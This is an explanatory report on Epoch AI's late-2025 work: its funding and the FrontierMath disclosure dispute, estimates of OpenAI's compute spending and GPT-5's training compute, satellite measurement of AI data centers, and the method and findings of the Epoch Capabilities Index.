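# Epoch AI in late 2025: the Capabilities Index, the data center database and the AI in 2030 report

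## Epoch AI and where an AI company's computing power goes

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute, founded in 2022, that gathers data on artificial intelligence, measures how capable AI models are, and forecasts where the technology is heading. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, justifies this work in *What is Epoch?* (2025) by arguing that a few people inside AI companies hold most of the information about AI development, while everyone else gets "a limited and delayed view". Epoch's staff try to fill the gap using company announcements, press reports, satellite images, building permits and test scores, and they publish most of the results for free.

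Epoch spent its early years under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money and legal duties for a younger project. In early 2025 it became an independent nonprofit with its own board. In its review of the year, Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff, $10.3 million raised and $5 million spent.

Its main publications in the second half of 2025 came within about eleven weeks of each other:

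- 16 September: Owen (2025), in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, extrapolated the growth in AI's inputs to the end of the decade and asked what the resulting systems could do, above all in science.
- 26 September: Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gave an estimate for OpenAI's newest model.
- 30 September: Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) opened a database of AI companies' revenue, staff and spending.
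- October: Epoch launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places AI models on one scale of general capability.
- 4 November: the Frontier Data Centers hub went live, a free database in which Epoch AI (2025) tracks the construction of the largest US AI data centers.
- Around the start of December: *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) appeared, the paper that sets out the method behind the index.

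### Funding and independence

Epoch AI's largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The grants listed in Epoch AI's *Our Funding* add up to about $48 million since June 2022, including $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also does paid work for clients including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the investment firm Sequoia Capital and the British government. It publishes the size of its larger donations but not what each client paid, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its budget comes from AI companies. It says only that most of its funding comes from grants and donations.

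Google DeepMind funded two of the works listed above. It commissioned the 2030 report, though Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* says the conclusions are the authors' own. It also paid for the *Rosetta Stone* paper, two of whose authors work at Google DeepMind. Epoch AI calls the index built on that paper an independent product and holds full rights over it. Still, Google DeepMind helped to pay for a method that now ranks Google's models against those of its rivals. This is less worrying than it sounds because Epoch has published the code, so anyone can rerun the calculation. Also, although Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the top score in November 2025, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI at the top a year later.

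The tie to OpenAI has done more damage. OpenAI commissioned Epoch's best-known benchmark, FrontierMath, a fixed set of very hard mathematics problems on which researchers score AI models. Epoch told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's funding only if they asked, and OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems. Critics objected when this came out. According to the news site AIChief, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, responded that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems and that Epoch had a separate "holdout" set for checking results. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, acknowledged at the time that Epoch had not yet verified the score OpenAI reported for its o3 model.

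Sevilla later called the late disclosure a mistake. He conceded in *What is Epoch?* that OpenAI's exclusive access "has diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access and name the funders before release. OpenAI also commissioned FrontierMath Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems that Epoch finished later in 2025. Twenty of them are in a private holdout set.

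Epoch describes itself as neutral on policy. It does not lobby or make policy recommendations, and when choosing partners it considers whether it will keep full editorial independence. However, it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, arguing that any gains would come in the scenarios where its work matters most. This gives it a modest financial interest in the AI growth it forecasts. The investments aren't evidence that Epoch has distorted a result, but they are a reason to prefer its estimates that come with public data and a repeatable method, such as the analysis of OpenAI's spending below.

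### Counting compute

"Compute" is the amount of calculation used to develop or run an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do each second, written FLOP/s. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) FLOP/s in a number format common in training. Because companies own a mix of chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak performance. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the electrical capacity the company disclosed for its data centers.

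Developers first pre-train a language model on enormous amounts of data, mostly text, so that it learns to predict what comes next. Post-training then makes the model useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Epoch uses "training compute" to mean the FLOP spent on pre-training and post-training in the final run, which produced the released model, excluding all earlier experiments.

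To get from FLOP to dollars, Epoch uses a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is within Epoch's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o. At 30% utilization, meaning 30% of its peak speed, an H100 chip does about 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. The run would therefore need about 28 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for about two months. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price, it would cost about $56 million.

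### What OpenAI's compute went on in 2024

That is a small sum next to what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, and one of Epoch's most-read analyses of 2025 examines the gap. Epoch AI started from reports in The Information and The New York Times, based on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. The reports gave figures of $3 billion for compute to train models, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years, meaning that the cost was spread over several years' accounts. Epoch guessed two years, which would make the real research outlay in 2024 $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research", so Epoch merged them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute. With inference, the total is $6.8 billion. OpenAI owned hardly any chips at the time, so these cloud rental bills cover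 essentially all the compute it had.

Epoch then estimated how much of the $5 billion went on final training runs. The largest was GPT-4.5. Drawing partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, Epoch estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. For GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo, the early "o-series" reasoning models and various updates, Epoch estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars. The final runs cost roughly $500 million in total.

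About 7% of OpenAI's compute spending went to the final training of models it released, about 26% to inference, and the remaining two thirds to other R&D. Epoch AI wrote in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that most of the compute went to experiments. "Experiments" is a loose label, because Epoch calculated that share by subtracting the final runs from the R&D total. The remainder includes small-scale trial runs, the generation of artificial training data, basic research, and models that OpenAI trained but never released.

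The inputs to this finding are uncertain, because the investor documents contained projections for the last quarter of 2024 and the two-year amortization is a guess, but the conclusion holds even if the errors are quite large. If OpenAI spread its research costs over four years instead of two, R&D compute rises to $7 billion and the share of final runs falls further. If GPT-4.5 was at the top of all three of Epoch's ranges, it cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the R&D bill. The inference figure probably leaves out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch thinks this was less than OpenAI's own inference bill, but even an equal amount would leave experiments with just over half of the enlarged total.

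Final training runs probably made up a larger share of OpenAI's computation than of its spending, because chips sit idle more during research, between runs or after a job has crashed, whereas engineers work hard to keep them busy in a final run. Denain and Wu (2026) raise this caveat in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a follow-up that checked whether OpenAI's 2024 spending was unusual. They used data from two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Those totals were more reliable than figures from leaked documents.

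| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs make up a minority of the R&D total at every company, which is decent support for the original finding because the companies are so different. The differences between the rows mean much less. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier experiment less because they can copy what worked for the leaders, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models, Hailuo. Leaving out Hailuo's training runs lowers the share to about 12%, but that is an underestimate because the R&D total still includes Hailuo's research.

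Developing a model costs several times more than its final training run, so a training-compute figure understates the total cost. Outsiders can estimate the final run more easily than the rest of the work, and regulators' compute thresholds often refer to it. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this can reproduce the result for much less than the leader paid.

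Denain and Wu say a lack of reliable spending data keeps them from covering more companies. Some of that data may come from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things to track publicly and included a snapshot of the company's own figures.

### Growth from 2024 to late 2026

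OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which relied on projections reported by The Information. This increase explains how GPT-5 could have used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final training run but, in Epoch's view, probably took more to develop when experiments are included.

OpenAI's total compute spending grew faster than its spending on R&D compute. Epoch AI cited reports that the total would pass $15 billion in 2025, which it described as around three times the 2024 level. Epoch's own breakdown put the 2024 total at $6.8 billion, which makes the increase closer to 2.2 times, so these figures are rough. If both 2025 projections were right, R&D fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending to 60% or less, and serving users accounted for most of the difference.

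According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's spending started far lower and has grown faster. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (18 November 2026) puts OpenAI's growth at 3x a year. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion.

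The Anthropic figure for 2026 rests on better evidence than anything Epoch had for OpenAI in 2024, because it comes from Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter, up from 48% in the quarter before. About half of the $9.9 billion went on short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. Part of the recent rise in spending therefore comes from higher prices. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity as data centers dedicated to it come online.

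## Estimating the computing power behind GPT-5 and inside new data centers

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so Epoch had to estimate the figure for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The estimate has a simple form:

total = pre-training compute × (1 + r)

Here r is the ratio of the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning to the compute it used for pre-training. Epoch's range for r was 0.1 to 2, which makes the total 1.1 to 3 times the pre-training compute. If pre-training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the total would be between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵. Epoch's median estimate was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it thought the true figure was probably below 10²⁶.

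The estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 is only about 2.4 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, whereas each earlier whole-number generation of GPT used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, according to Epoch. GPT-5 probably also used less than GPT-4.5, but Epoch's estimates for GPT-4.5 vary. A mid-2025 Epoch list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP put it at 6.4 × 10²⁵, a number inferred from its benchmark scores. When Epoch estimated OpenAI's spending, it used ranges for the size of the cluster and the length of the training run that imply a higher figure. At 30% utilization, the middle of those ranges gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the bottom of both gives more than 9 × 10²⁵.

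The hardware-based figure deserves more weight because Epoch's benchmark method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models whose compute was known. If the hardware figure is right, GPT-5 took roughly a quarter as much compute as GPT-4.5.

### Why OpenAI used less, and what Epoch expected next

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimated that new methods for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. It also estimated that these methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with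 $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Epoch calls these numbers rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time and the spare compute. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs tasks and data that take time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected something called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch is inferring OpenAI's motives from the outside, but its explanation is plausible.

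Epoch expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. Tripling reinforcement learning adds only 2% to total training compute when it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, but doubles the total when it uses as much as pre-training. Epoch therefore thought that growth at this rate could not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It was unsure because developers might run short of good pre-training data or reinforcement-learning tasks, and because "training compute" is hard to define. For example, if a large model generates the training data for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should count.

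### The prediction and the method after a year

The GPT-6 prediction was probably right. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips, according to the Chinese gaming site 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). Each chip has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100. At 30% utilization, 100,000 of them would pass the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in about a month, and the top of Epoch's ranges in a little over two months. Brockman's figure doesn't include how long the training took, so this is an inference, but a run of only a few weeks on a cluster that size would be surprising.

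Epoch's broader expectation that training compute for leading models would return to its old growth looks weaker. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

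Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders have generally overestimated Claude's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had corrected an earlier overestimate in 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the correction on his blog. Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments on cost to estimate that model's training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

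Epoch had less evidence for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It gave a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶, with the true figure probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. Kaplan's statement covers only models from 2026 and allows for exceptions, so it doesn't test this estimate directly. But if stronger models a year later mostly took less than 10²⁶, the lower half of Epoch's range now looks more likely. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 series and has lowered his estimate, but he points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

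Benchmark-based estimates are likely to be too high because they assume that a new model needed about as much compute as earlier models with the same score. As algorithms improve, reaching that score takes less compute. For this reason, Epoch declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores. It didn't use the method on reasoning models either. The GPT-5 estimate partly avoids the problem because it treats pre-training and reinforcement learning separately, but anyone outside OpenAI still has to guess the size of the pre-training run.

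Kaplan's data also support Epoch's explanation of GPT-5. Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 149 for o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The test set-ups differed, so small gaps in the index mean little. But o3's 12-point lead is consistent with Epoch's account that post-training can more than make up for weaker pretraining.

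### How Epoch measures a data center from outside

The computing power of chips is easier to estimate once they are in a building, because most of the equipment that cools them is outdoors. Epoch used this fact to build its Frontier Data Centers hub, which it has since renamed. The data in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) is free to download and reuse with credit.

Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Epoch's *Methodology* gives the example of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. The New York Times had reported that they existed, and satellite images of Madison County showed a large area of freshly cleared land. Epoch's staff recognized the buildings there because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. The combination of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes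 an AI data center from a warehouse. The most common error at this stage is missing a site altogether. Epoch says the many data centers below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a significant amount of compute.

The next step is to measure the cooling. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment limits how many chips can run. Epoch identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans' diameter or the unit's floor area. It then applies a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas turn the result into power:

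IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Using the wrong value would change the estimate of facility power by about a sixth.

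The cooling model is the least certain part of the method. Product specifications suggest that true capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but the errors Epoch has seen in practice are smaller. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow given in a permit converts to almost exactly the same capacity. Where Epoch could compare the model with another figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch had adjusted the model using those same comparisons, so this range makes the model look more accurate than it is. A better guide is Epoch's estimate that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

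Mistaking the type of cooling causes much larger errors. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. The model can't handle Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

To get from power to compute, Epoch needs to know which chips are inside. Companies sometimes disclose this. More often Epoch infers it from its database of who owns which chips, assuming that a company installs chips about three months after buying them. It divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips. It then converts the chips to H100-equivalents. A 1 GW site filled with the Blackwell chips in NVIDIA's GB200 servers, rated at 1.2 kilowatts each, would work out like this:

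| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facility power | given | 1,000 MW |
| IT power | 1,000 MW ÷ 1.3 | 769 MW |
| Number of chips | 769 MW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) | about 368,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 368,000 × 2.53 | about 930,000 |
| Capital cost | 0.769 GW × $38 billion | about $29 billion |

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the network. If the IT power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the compute would be anywhere from 660,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and the cost between $21 billion and $41 billion. A wrong guess about which chips the site uses matters as much, since the same site filled with actual H100s would hold little more than half a million of them.

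### Why the cost per gigawatt seems not to add up

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Epoch also said that facility power is usually about 1.3 times IT power. Dividing $44 billion by 1.3 gives $34 billion per gigawatt of facility power, but Epoch quoted a figure closer to $30 billion.

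The likely explanation is that "server power" is narrower than IT power. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to get IT power, which also covers equipment outside the AI servers. A gigawatt of server power therefore needs about 1.14 × 1.3 = 1.48 GW of facility power, and $44 billion ÷ 1.48 is just under $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI's current methodology gives a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is close to $44 billion ÷ 1.14. The apparent fall from $44 billion to $38 billion is therefore mostly due to the change of unit.

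Epoch uses the same cost per watt for every site, whatever its chips or opening date. Real costs depend on negotiated chip prices, local wages and tax breaks. The estimate measures the capital a working site requires, which may differ from what its owner has paid so far because loans can run for years.

### Checking against permits

Permits provide a separate check on the satellite work. Data centers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application often includes the building plans and the number and size of the generators. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak power. But companies increasingly install much less at the largest AI sites, so Epoch compares backup capacity with other evidence.

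This approach worked well for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which is better documented than most. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, drawn from direct reports and from its own models of cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

### What the hub showed at launch

The 13 sites in the first version, all in the United States, together had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that roughly 15 million had been delivered to customers worldwide, so these sites held about a sixth of the total. Some delivered chips were presumably not yet running, which would make the sites' share of working compute higher.

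Epoch expected xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 100,000 at the leading sites of mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater and Meta's Hyperion would be larger still, each reaching about 5 million when complete. Fairwater would cost more than $100 billion, the most of any site in the hub. Epoch expected Fairwater's first phase to open in March 2026 and the whole site to be running by September 2027. Hyperion's first phase would follow in January 2028.

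Epoch also forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power, enough for around a million American homes:

- Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, in Indiana: January 2026
- xAI's Colossus 2: February 2026
- Microsoft's Fayetteville site, in Georgia: March 2026, though only just
- Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio: May 2026
- OpenAI's Stargate Abilene: July 2026

There is only indirect evidence of how accurate these forecasts were. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. At that pace, a record starting at 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach about 600,000 in February 2026 and 930,000, the figure for 1 GW in the worked example, only around the middle of the year. This suggests that the forecast date for Colossus 2 was a few months too early. The trend is weaker evidence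 about New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own Trainium chips. These do less computing per watt, so the site could pass 1 GW without setting a record for compute. The trend also doesn't show whether the other three sites met their forecast dates.

Delays would not be unusual. Among the sites Epoch tracked, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Companies also change their plans after receiving permits, as Microsoft did when it paused work on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

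### China and the verification of AI agreements

The first version of the hub had no sites in China. Epoch has since added sites abroad, accepting smaller ones there to balance the coverage, but the database remains mostly American. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Chinese sites are harder to study with the same method because their substations are often indoors, which removes one of the visual clues, and because the availability of permits varies greatly around the world. Using the hub to compare American and Chinese capacity would probably overstate the American lead.

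Many proposals to limit AI by international agreement depend on governments being able to check each other's compute. The hub shows that outsiders can find a gigawatt site and estimate its size without its owner's cooperation, so at least a treaty limiting the construction of very large data centers would be fairly easy to monitor.

Limits on individual training runs would be much harder to monitor, and Kaplan's disclosure makes the problem worse. At 30% utilization, about 15,000 Blackwell chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at a site of only about 40 MW, and Epoch says it misses many data centers under 100 MW. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, citing Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in algorithms while monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. That plan fails sooner if smaller clusters are enough to exploit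 the advances.

Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. By his rough estimate, a model at the level of Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the latest algorithms, and a stronger one would take more. Inspectors could lower their threshold to match. Anthropic has suggested a similar change for regulation, proposing since June 2026 that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, IT之家 reports. But a company can report its training runs to a regulator, whereas satellite images show only how much computing a site could do. Epoch sometimes can't tell which company is using the chips, even at sites it has measured well.

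## How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale

To see how much capability developers get from their compute, researchers need a measure that stays useful for years. Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that leading models score too high for the test to distinguish them. Hard tests can't distinguish weaker models. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath.

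The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models tested on different benchmarks by linking the benchmarks through the models they have in common. If some models have been tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and others on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the overlaps show how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty. A model tested only on the easy benchmark can then go on the same scale as one tested only on the hard benchmark. Exam designers use a similar method, called item response theory, to compare students who answered different questions.

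### From test scores to a capability number

The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rests on one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. It is steep when the questions are similarly hard and shallow when they range from easy to very hard.

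Here are the expected scores on two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 2.5, using the paper's capability estimates:

| Model | Capability (C) | Expected score if α = 2 | Expected score if α = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 57% | 71% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 14% | under 1% |

For GPT-5 and the shallower slope, the calculation is σ(2 × 0.15) = σ(0.3) = 57%. The steeper benchmark separates GPT-5 from GPT-4.5 more clearly, but it barely distinguishes weaker models from one another and would saturate sooner.

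Epoch estimates C, D and α from the benchmark scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Epoch ran some of the tests itself and took the other scores from outside sources. It left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The fitting program takes a few seconds to run. It starts from the same values for every model and benchmark, then adjusts them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

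The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019, to 0 and its slope to 1. Using a different reference benchmark changes the results very little.

For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In the paper, the two models score 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit there equals about 24 index points. Because the zero is arbitrary, only the differences between scores are meaningful, and a score of 150 against 130 doesn't make GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

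### How fast capability has grown

Among models that set a new record on release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 index points. That is about as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were a few months apart.

To give the units some meaning, Epoch compared them with time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete at a set success rate, such as 50%. Epoch fitted a formula to about 60% of METR's models and checked it on the rest:

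time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit was close (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). Eighteen individual benchmarks had enough data for the same fit, and their median R² was 0.62. The formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours. It also implies that the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units (4.5 index points), or about every four months at 0.55 units a year.

#### Doing the same with less compute

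The index can also separate progress that comes from more compute from progress that comes from better methods. Epoch used a second equation:

C = k × log(F) + b

F is training compute in FLOP, k is the capability gained from more compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods, including the training data. To estimate k, Epoch looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same training recipe at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

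exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A capability that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP one year would take about 10²⁵ the next. By this estimate, better methods account for roughly half of the annual rise in capability.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the original Llama family gives a factor of 5, while Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. When Epoch estimated k from every model with known compute, the factor for the most capable models fell to 2.7, while an ordinary regression gave about 20. Efficiency has almost certainly improved quickly, and Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP fits that, but the sixfold figure is too uncertain to support a precise forecast.

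#### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch also used the index to look for a sudden acceleration, which might occur if AI began to automate AI research. A program fits two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models, chooses the date where the lines meet, and flags an acceleration if the later line is at least twice as steep. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and so just under the threshold.

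On simulated data, the test usually detected a real doubling within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The result for 2024 would therefore be weak evidence by itself. Epoch AI found a similar change in METR's time horizons, whose growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. This adds some support because the index doesn't include METR's tasks, although both measures lean towards coding and other technical work.

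In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* provided better evidence. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and judged each curve by how well it predicted later models. The index, METR's time horizons and a new mathematics index all showed an acceleration. The best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems called WeirdML, showed no change of pace, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

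The three measures that sped up focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### GPT-5 on the benchmarks

Many people found GPT-5 a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been. To test that impression, Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using benchmarks that were prominent in each period and that the older model had struggled with. Both sets of gains were large. METR's time horizon grew 36-fold in the first period and 25-fold in the second, and both increases fit the long-term trend.

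On the index, GPT-5 scores about 1 unit above GPT-4, a larger gain than the 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That comparison is uncertain because few benchmark scores exist for GPT-3. The conversion from index scores to time horizons is also imprecise, predicting a 48-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5, nearly twice what METR measured. But neither measure supports the view that progress had stalled. A more likely reason for the disappointment with GPT-5 is that users had already seen much of the improvement in the strong models OpenAI released in between, including GPT-4o and o3.

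Users can choose how much GPT-5 reasons before it answers. Epoch's first scores for the model were wrong because a bug in Epoch's code ran the "high" setting as "medium", Aigazine reported. After the correction, high beat medium by 27% to 25% on FrontierMath and by 91% to 87% on a mock mathematics competition. Yet Epoch lists high at 149.6 on the index and medium at 150.0. The 90% confidence interval for the similar GPT-5.1 is more than two points wide, so a gap of 0.4 points is too small to rank the two settings reliably.

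#### A close look at one benchmark

An index built from benchmarks also has their faults. OSWorld, one of the benchmarks in the paper, tests whether AI models can use a computer. In each of its 361 tasks, the model gets an instruction and a Linux machine, and a program checks the machine's final state. At Epoch AI, one researcher inspected every task and another checked a sample.

Most tasks, such as duplicating two slides in a presentation, would take a person only a few minutes. About 15% need only typed commands, and in another 30% a model can replace much of the clicking with a script. A rising score may therefore reflect better programming as much as better use of a screen. About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. In one, the model must find rental cars available on certain dates, but the checking program also requires a noon pickup time that isn't in the instructions.

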